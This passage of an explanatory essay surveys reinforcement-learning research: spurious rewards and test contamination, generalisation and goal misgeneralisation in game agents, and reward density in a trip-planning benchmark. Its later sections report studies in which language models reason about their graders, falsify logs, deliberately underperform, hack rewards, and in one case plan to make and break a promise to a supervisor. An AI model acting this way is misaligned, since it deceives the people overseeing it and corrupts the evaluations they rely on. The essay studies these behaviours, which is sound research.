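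With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally common, so without clipping their effects cancel on average. With clipping, a token whose probability has risen by more than 20% is pushed back down on average, and one whose probability has fallen too far is pushed back up. But a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 can never rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02, so clipping can push it up but never down. Over many updates, this could make outputs that were already likely, such as Python code, even more likely.

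When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the model did not show the same improvement in 650 steps, but runs with other random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Mao and colleagues also saw gains in a set of 55 runs in which no token crossed the 20% clipping limits. Clipping may make the effect more reliable, but models can improve without it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the effect of clipping is too weak to teach a model anything useful directly. They found that clipping lowers the model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different answers. A model with low entropy gives much the same answer every time. This could help a model whose most probable answer is usually right, and other researchers have reported gains from training models to be more confident. But Chen and colleagues found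 that accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, so greater confidence isn't a sufficient explanation either.

### Test questions the model had seen

Wu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the gains on MATH-500, which is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue, it often reproduced the rest of the question. This would be unlikely if the problems were new to it.

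| Test and model | Rest of question reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This test used a version of LiveMathBench that was newer than the model. The difference between the two tests is very strong evidence of *contamination*, meaning that test questions were in the pre-training data. On this account, random rewards help the model recall answers it has memorised.

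The gains on two sets of competition problems fit this account. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, which may have been in the pre-training data. On AIME 2025, which was written later, the weak and random rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

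Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the trained model. As training with wrong rewards went on, the model became more confident of the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting ordinary text, including the questions themselves. The researchers traced the answers to a few middle layers, where strengthening or weakening particular units could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests.

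Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic, such as long expressions with fractions and squares. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains.

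The experiment does not fully separate these explanations. Long decimal arithmetic is a different skill from the maths in MATH-500, and a habit of writing code that the model can't run may not help much with such arithmetic. The comparison also shows only two random-reward runs for each problem length. If half of all such runs succeeded, as in one of the OLMo experiments below, both runs would fail a quarter of the time.

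There is also evidence that random rewards can improve models without memorised answers. Chen and colleagues report gains in the Llama and QwQ families as well as in Qwen-Math. They argue that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that a coin toss could reward. If a model gets 80% of its answers right, a group of ten contains two wrong answers, and on average one is rewarded. At 20%, eight are wrong and on average four are rewarded. However, a coin toss also penalises more of the stronger model's correct answers, and because GRPO compares answers within a group, having mostly correct answers doesn't by itself determine the direction of the update.

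*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review published in October, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The explanations are also compatible. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have recalled some answers, solved other problems by writing more code, and gained further points by learning the format.

### Two checkpoints with the same score

Mao and colleagues used random rewards to find out how much a model could gain from further training. They studied OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had published *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at many points during training. OLMo-2 first trained mostly on web text (pre-training) and then on a smaller, selected mixture that included more maths (mid-training).

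The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems and kept 200 for testing. They trained each checkpoint for 500 updates, using four answers to a question per update, and compared rewarding correct answers with assigning rewards by coin toss. Because the problems were new, the models were unlikely to recall particular answers, although OLMo-2's mid-training had included similar problems.

Two of the checkpoints each scored 3.5% before this training. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%, so the starting score was a poor guide to what each could learn. A judge faces the same problem when two teams start from models that look equally weak, because one model may be much closer to a solution.

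The response to random rewards developed later than the response to correct ones:

- After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- At the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%. Random rewards added 4.3.
- After another 5 billion tokens, now in mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a start of 13.5%.

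The eight runs behind the last average fell into two groups. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The average effect of random rewards also varied widely across twelve mid-training checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

### The same answers and the same coin tosses

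If a later checkpoint gains more only because it writes better answers, the difference should disappear when both checkpoints learn from the same answers. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and both then trained on each set with identical random rewards. Each combination of checkpoint and answer set had 16 runs. The final column below is calculated from the others.

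| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Best run | Mean gain | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers, which Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for by itself. But with the earlier checkpoint's answers, nearly all of the difference comes from one run, which gained 66.5 points to reach 80.0%. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each. The evidence is much stronger with the later checkpoint's answers, where the advantage remains large without the best run.

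In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from later in mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and replaced the maths problems in its training prompts with random tokens. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and write the answer in a given format. Some runs still improved a great deal, and the best of 32 reached 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, every measured score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

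So the model could improve without seeing any real problems or feedback about correctness, as long as the prompt indicated the kind of task. Mao and colleagues interpret this as training that makes existing knowledge easier to use. They admit that the change may be superficial, such as a better way of choosing words. The test prompts contained the same instruction, so the model may have learned only how to respond to that instruction. Answers were also limited to 96 tokens, which would favour a model that learned to answer briefly.

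Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. Training with random rewards on a narrow set of maths prompts could improve a model's maths if the model was already likely to answer correctly. Training with them on a broad mixture of prompts made the model's output more random and its abilities worse. The narrow sets had 100 prompts and the broad ones 10,000, so the number of prompts, as well as their variety, may have contributed to the difference.

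### Why the best run is a poor summary

The most striking OLMo figures, such as 68.5% and 80.0%, come from the best of many runs. Those best runs did produce better models, and the gains were not just luck in the test, since a score of 68.5% on 200 problems has a standard error of only about 3 points. But a team that trained once with random rewards would usually have seen a much smaller gain.

Choosing the best run also brings back the information about correctness that random rewards were meant to exclude, because someone has to mark each trained model's answers to know which did best. Mao and colleagues prove that picking one of N runs conveys at most log₂ N bits of this information, which is 3 bits for eight runs and 5 bits for 32. Even one bit is enough to choose between a very good model and a useless one, so the selection can matter even though it conveys little compared with thousands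 of rewards.

Before the main experiments, the researchers used 1,224 exploratory runs to choose the learning rate and one other setting. Designers do the same hidden search when they try one reward after another. A fair control therefore reports the average and spread of all runs, with an equal number of runs for random and correct rewards.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If random rewards can improve a model, perhaps correct rewards also do little more than bring out what it can already do. Researchers test this by letting the model try each problem many times. The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

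pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Training makes the model much better at problem A but stops it from ever solving problem B.

| Model | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained with RLVR did far better than the original models when given one attempt at a problem, but the original models solved a wider range of problems when given many attempts, such as a hundred. On this view, RLVR makes a model more reliable without giving it new abilities. Shao and colleagues think this is true at the amounts of computing used in open research, though longer training might do more.

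One weakness of the argument is that a model with many attempts can reach a short numerical answer by faulty reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that Llama3.1-8B had solved one AIME 2025 problem this way, so a high pass@k doesn't always mean that the model had the ability. Mao and colleagues add that repeated sampling shows what a model can do now, which may differ from what it could learn to do.

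Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment provides some evidence that training can give a model new abilities. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. It seems to have learned to combine single arithmetic steps, which it could already do well, into longer calculations. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model would never have succeeded, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass the same test.

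Clay and colleagues tested the limit more directly by changing how likely a model was to produce a particular film quotation. When only the complete quotation was rewarded, a model that produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so after a slow start. As in the corridor, sparse reward prevented learning in a smaller model that produced the quotation about 0.5% of the time, and in models trained beforehand to avoid it.

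The researchers then gave a model partial reward based on how few letters it would have to change to turn its answer into the quotation. They also gave a model partial credit for five steps towards solving an AIME problem. They conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced before. RLVR is therefore not limited in principle to abilities that the model already has. In both tasks, however, the researchers built the partial rewards from a known answer, so the rewards guided the model towards the new behaviour.

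## Testing the trained agent in changed conditions

Controls on training can show that an agent found its own solution, but that solution may work only where the agent learned it. To test whether it transfers, we have to change the agent's surroundings without training it further. A new level can reveal whether the agent memorised its moves, and moving the goal can reveal what it learned to pursue.

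### New levels of the same game

In 2018 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of mazes and tested them on new mazes of the same kind. Agents that all earned the best possible reward in training could get drastically different results in the new mazes. Common ways of adding randomness to training did not reliably prevent or reveal these differences.

Storing the solutions to a set of mazes takes little memory. If a maze takes 20 moves to solve, with four possible directions at each move, the list of moves takes up 40 bits. The lists for 1,000 mazes fit into 5 kilobytes, while a network with a million weights usually takes up about 4 megabytes. The agent also has to recognise each maze, but it could still get a perfect score on all 1,000 without learning how to solve mazes in general.

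Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how many training levels an agent needs before it stops relying on memory. In their game CoinRun (2018), a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, and a program generates the levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and some gap remained even with 16,000. Cobbe's team then released Procgen (2019), a set of 16 games with generated levels, in which agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In Procgen's standard generalisation test at the hard setting, agents train on 500 levels and then play levels from the full range.

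Anyone judging whether an agent generalises needs to know how many levels it trained on and whether its reported score comes from those same levels. If the agent got a new level in every episode, its training score is a score on new levels. If it saw the same 500 levels throughout, a high training score doesn't show that it can play others.

The figures from 2018 and 2019 reflect the methods of that time. In 2021 Ankesh Anand and colleagues reported the best Procgen test scores up to then, using an agent that planned ahead with a learned model of the game. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 now test the strongest systems on unfamiliar games instead of unfamiliar levels.

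A good score on new levels shows that the agent is not just repeating a memorised list of moves for each level. But the new levels still share every feature that the level generator never varies, and the agent may depend on any of these.

### Altered states and rearranged games

Researchers can look for such dependence by changing the game while a trained agent is playing. Sam Witty and colleagues did this in 2018 with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They distinguished states that the agent normally reaches, states that it could reach but normally doesn't, and states that no sequence of moves could produce, such as a board from which the experimenter has removed an enemy.

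The agent, a deep Q-network, made poor decisions in states that differed only slightly from its usual ones. The researchers had not searched for states that would confuse it. Its skilful play had made it seem to understand the layout of the game, but observers had seen it only in situations that its own play had produced.

In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues tested learning methods on altered versions of the brick-breaking game Breakout. In one version they moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks, and in another they put an obstacle in the middle of the screen. A3C, a standard deep learning method of the time, did well in the original game but badly in several variants. The researchers' own method, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, coped much better. However, it was given a list of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to find them in the image itself.

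These experiments give reason to doubt that an agent has learned how balls and paddles behave just because it plays well. They provide less evidence about what it learned instead. An agent that misses the ball after someone moves the paddle may have learned to respond to particular pixel patterns, or it may understand the bounce but misjudge the new distance. Moving the paddle may also make the game harder for anyone, and a person who has practised with it in one position might do worse at first too.

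### Making the game easier

If an agent does worse after a change that makes the game easier for people, greater difficulty isn't a good explanation. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on Atari games using such changes. The games' source code isn't public, so they changed values in each game's memory while it ran. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

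In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving blocks of ice, and one variation lines the blocks up and keeps them still. In Kangaroo, a variation removes the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill the player. A variation of Space Invaders moves the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, a change people often don't notice.

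In Pong, an agent can play well while relying on the wrong information. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height, and agents learn to use it. In one variation, the opponent stands still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agent's task is no harder, since it can still see the ball, but it loses the clue and its performance drops.

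Researchers can make pictures of which parts of the screen influence an agent. For agents trained on Pong, these pictures highlight the ball and both paddles, as we would expect from a player that understands the game. They would not have revealed that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is.

Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. Performance fell for every kind. IMPALA, which uses a larger network than most of the others, still scored above expert humans on average. SCoBots, which work with objects and the relations between them, had the smallest drop, at about 20%. The agents had trained with sticky actions, which stop memorised lists of moves from working. They could therefore react to what happened in the game but still depend on a clue that the variation removed.

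For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for another 15. The researchers did not recruit professional gamers, because they wanted to measure how well people adapt rather than their general skill at games. The researchers report that people maintained their performance in many variations and adapted far better than the agents.

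The comparison favours people in two ways. They could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights stayed fixed, and the researchers chose variations in which most agents did badly. Points are also an imperfect measure when the game changes. A player of Kangaroo can earn points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes some points as well as the danger. These limitations don't explain why an agent that can cross a busy road has trouble with stationary cars. The study is good evidence against treating a superhuman score as a sign of humanlike understanding, but it leaves open whether an agent could adapt if it were allowed to keep learning.

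### A coin in a different place

An agent that fails in the tests above usually loses some of its skill. An agent can also fail by keeping its skill and using it to pursue something the designer didn't intend, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in versions of CoinRun and other Procgen games in which one detail never varied, then tested them with that detail changed.

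In CoinRun, the agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
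| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | A yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

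The training reward was correct in all four games. In CoinRun, the agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, with none for running right. But "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, just as "go to the goal" and "go right" did in the corridor. Which one the agent learns then depends on other things, such as which is easier for its network to represent.

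Training on more levels doesn't help if the coin is in the same place in all of them. An agent could train on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, pass a test on 100,000 new levels of the same kind, and still have learned to ignore the coin. But when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent was much less likely to run past it in the test.

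We can see why with a rough calculation. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in 40% of the levels where its place is random. If 2% of training levels are like this, the agent's average reward is

10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.4) = 9.88

An agent that always goes to the coin gets 10. The difference is small, but without the unusual levels it is zero, so no amount of training could favour one behaviour over the other.

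Showing that an agent isn't pursuing the intended goal is easier than establishing which goal it is pursuing. In CoinRun, an agent heading for a tall wall would have looked much like one that had learned to run right, though further tests favoured running right as the explanation. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they had not learned to ignore it completely. In the maze with coloured objects, whether the behaviour was a mistake depends on whether the designer meant "reach yellow things" or "reach lines", and a designer who never decided can't say that the agent learned the wrong goal.

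Langosco and colleagues also propose a test of whether an agent has a goal. It compares two kinds of explanation for the agent's recorded behaviour, one in which the agent is pursuing some reward function and one in which it is following a fixed rule without aiming at anything. If the first kind explains the behaviour better and the agent gets a low reward in the changed environment, they call this goal misgeneralisation.

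The two explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart in the corridor, because an agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand wall makes the same moves as one that simply steps right in every cell. CoinRun is more informative because the agent has to jump at the right times in levels it has never seen, so "press right" describes its behaviour poorly. The experiment works best with an agent that has already passed the test on new levels, since we would learn little about the goal of an agent that fell into the first hole.

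### Predicting the goal from the training history

A reward can be consistent with several goals, so it would be useful to predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then trained on another object, and some also saw objects that earned no reward. After training, each agent chose between two objects in 276 different pairings, with 100 episodes per pairing.

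The agents' choices depended on their earlier training as well as their latest. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses mostly strengthened its preference for red, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

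Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, from which it calculates how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's total value is the sum of its colour and shape values. The method then simulates training. Each stage raises the value of its goal object until the simulated agent pursues it about as reliably as the real agents do. This also changes the value of other objects, depending on how similarly the network treats them and the goal. The researchers estimate these similarities from the agents' choices.

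Their published estimates let us follow one prediction. For an agent trained only on red crosses, a blue cross gets a value of about 0.57 and a red diamond about −0.94. Reaching neither object has a value of 0. The method turns these values into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total:

| Outcome | Value | *e* to that power | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
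| Reaches the blue cross | 0.57 | 1.77 | 56% |
| Reaches the red diamond | −0.94 | 0.39 | 12% |
| Reaches neither | 0 | 1 | 32% |

So the agent should usually prefer the right shape in the wrong colour. The agent trained on red crosses did strongly prefer crosses to red things. But an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds, because crosses were the most influential shape for these networks.

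In 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Accuracy was 79.0% when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7% on the same measures.

These percentages come from the same agents used to fit the method's 57 settings, so they don't measure how well it predicts the choices of new agents. But the method probably hadn't just memorised the data, because the prediction error rose by only about 1% when Brown and Young held back a quarter of the training histories at a time. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance.

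Training order mattered less than the individual examples suggest. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous was almost as accurate, at 87.1%. All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm, and each training history had only one run. We can't tell from these results what a robot or a language model will pursue. But anyone judging an agent has reason to ask about every stage of its training, since a goal from an early stage can survive a later one that never rewards it.

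### Whether agents learn to pursue reward

Reward itself is a possible goal that fits every training environment, but researchers disagree about whether trained agents come to pursue it. In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that we should not assume they do. He described reward as a signal that training uses to strengthen the computations that led to it. The result may be an agent that seeks coins, or a collection of habits, and neither needs a concept of reward.

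The corridor agent fits this description. It chooses each step from its cell number and never receives the reward as an input, so after training it still walks to the goal even if nobody calculates the reward. Exploration also matters, because training can strengthen only what the agent does. If the agent never tries to tamper with the device that gives the reward, it is never rewarded for tampering.

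Critics replied that this may hold for simple agents but not for ones that understand their situation. Suppose a grader sometimes rewards answers that look right but aren't. A model that tries to work out what the grader will reward earns more reward in those cases than a model that tries to do the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, should then favour the first model over time. On this view, an agent learns to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the reward matches success at the task almost perfectly throughout training.

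Early in training, the task and the reward may agree closely enough that an agent learns to pursue the task itself. If it later understands how training works, it might avoid chances to get undeserved reward because taking them would change its goal. It is hard to predict whether a real training run would go this way.

Part of the dispute is about words. A learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high return, but we can't infer from this what the resulting policy pursues. Some critics said earlier work on AI safety had made this distinction. Reinforcement learning also covers many designs. An agent that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the best plan does pursue reward, or at least its own prediction of it, because its designers built it that way.

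The remaining disagreement is about which kind of thinking training is likely to produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning, and adds that the same features favour several related motives. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make it dominant even if it was very improbable at the start. One reason to expect this is that working out what earns reward is useful in every environment, unlike a habit suited to only one. A toy model can't show how much variety a real system would need.

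Reward-seeking would also be harder to correct than the mistake in CoinRun. Moving the coin in a few training levels makes "run to the end" earn less than "go to the coin". No similar change makes "do whatever earns reward" earn less, because an agent that can detect what is rewarded will adapt.

### Reasoning about the grader

Researchers can study this question more directly in language models, which often write out their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported on a stage in training its reasoning model o3 that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. During this stage, the model increasingly reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. The increase appeared both on difficult engineering tasks and in tests of the model's honesty and obedience.

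In those tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had not trained on tasks of this kind. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

Later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3.

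| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the first test, the model's misconduct also fell, from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. In a sample of everyday ChatGPT traffic, about 0.03% of replies contained confirmed cases of such reasoning.

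A model might notice that someone is grading it and still do what the user wants. To find out whether it pursues the grader's approval, researchers have to change what it believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment at OpenAI and Apollo Research and reported it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preference as a fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test. The documents didn't show any AI model acting on the preference, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

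The researchers first changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time, which gave misleading results. A model that learns that the grader likes a style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The final method therefore uses two copies of the model. One learns that the grader wants behaviour A and the company's leaders want B, and the other learns the reverse. If both copies do what the grader wants, a wish to please the leaders can't explain their behaviour.

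Researchers applied the method to early and late checkpoints from the same part of o3's training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its programming task.

| What the model learned | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
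| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leaders considered broken promises a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and decided to make the promise and break it. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. Testing only the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty would have shown a model that kept its promises 91% of the time.

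The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 tests, the model increasingly chose what the grader preferred over what users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law called for. This increase was clear in some tests but uncertain in others. When the grader was not one of the options, the model's choices changed much less. This makes it less likely that the late checkpoint was simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every comparison.

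Højmark and colleagues checked the method on open models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests it rated the model trained to please users as slightly more inclined to follow the grader. They think this model had learned its role poorly. They also tested two Redwood Research models whose training had led them to cheat on programming tasks. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was only 15, up from 2. A model can therefore learn reward hacking without becoming very sensitive to what it believes about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests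 out of habit.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Turner's view, which would let us dismiss the idea that training produces agents that pursue reward. They fit his more modest point that reward doesn't automatically become the goal, since the early checkpoint had already had some of the same training and was much less sensitive to the grader. The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, and from checkpoints without the safety training that the released model had. The method also changes the model it is meant to measure. Even the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

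Other models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 represented more and less exploitable training environments differently, and increasingly so during training. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The experiment shows that the representation affected what the model did, but it doesn't measure how the model would choose between a grader and its developers.

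Researchers also want to know what in training causes such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to find the causes of unwanted traits early enough to change the training.

It also remains unclear why the late checkpoint followed the grader. It may have valued approval for its own sake or sought it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that the 2026 results fit both explanations. Both kinds of model would behave alike as long as the grader had power over them, but the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect what it cared about.

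## Whether denser rewards make agents transfer less

When a heavily shaped agent fails in new conditions, the cause could be the shaping or the narrowness of its training. In the corridor, if the goal is always at the right-hand end, the agent may learn only "go right", whether the reward guides every step or comes only at the goal. If the goal is instead placed at either end at random, and the agent can see which, "go right" fails half the time, so the agent learns to go to the goal under both rewards. In this case, transfer depends on how varied the training is, not on how dense the reward is.

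In a larger environment, shaping could itself affect transfer because it changes where the agent goes. In a maze, an agent given V* as its potential soon stops entering dead ends, while an unshaped agent spends much of its training in them. If a test starts both agents in a dead end, only the unshaped agent has had much practice at getting out.

A detailed reward can also favour something slightly different from the task. In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, one model was already likely to produce the quotation. It ended up giving the exact quotation less often with partial credit for similar letters than with a reward for exact matches alone, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as an exact match.

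### Four rewards for planning a trip

Researchers have to change only the reward to separate the two causes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that plan trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The model uses six tools to look up flights, distances, rooms and so on, then writes an itinerary. A program checks the plan against eight common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and against the user's constraints, such as the budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

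The sparsest of the four rewards is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The semi-sparse reward adds 1 for passing all the common-sense checks and 1 for meeting all the user's constraints. The dense reward also adds the share of checks passed in each group. The staged reward uses the dense reward for the first two passes through the training requests, the semi-sparse reward for the next two, and the sparsest reward for the fifth and last.

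| Plan | Success only | Semi-sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 7 of 8 common-sense rules and 1 of 2 constraints | 0 | 0 | 1.375 |
| Passes all 8 rules and 1 of 2 constraints | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Passes everything | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each of the four rewards arrives once, after the model has finished its plan. "Dense" here means finer partial credit, not more frequent reward, so the study provides no evidence about rewards for individual steps.

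Wu and colleagues first trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to imitate 1,198 successful plans by a much larger model. They then trained the models with GRPO on 1,000 new requests, using the same settings for every reward. They tested the models on 1,000 other trips and on an *out-of-domain test*, which uses tasks of a different kind from those in training. This test consisted of seven sets of factual questions, which the models answered using a Wikipedia search tool. The table gives the percentage of successful trips and the average percentage of correct answers.

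| Reward | 1.5B: trips | 1.5B: questions | 3B: trips | 3B: questions | 7B: trips | 7B: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 30.7 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 31.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 31.6 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 16.9 | 49.9 | 35.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

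With the dense reward, the largest model planned trips best, but its question-answering accuracy was 5.2 points lower than before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues conclude that overly dense rewards make a model overfit to TravelPlanner and lose some of its general skill at finding information. They recommend the semi-sparse reward as the best balance.

### Does density explain the loss?

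Density doesn't seem to explain the loss. If it did, the sparsest reward should have caused the least, but the largest model also lost 3.2 points with the success-only reward. At 3B the dense and success-only rewards gave the same score on the questions, and at 1.5B the dense reward gave a higher score. The average scores across the three sizes are 30.9 for the dense reward and 30.7 for the success-only reward.

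The semi-sparse reward has better support, since it beat both of the others on the questions at every size. Moderate partial credit could really help, but then something other than density must explain why the success-only reward did worse. The staged reward doesn't fit a simple pattern either, since it came first on the questions at 3B and last at 1.5B.

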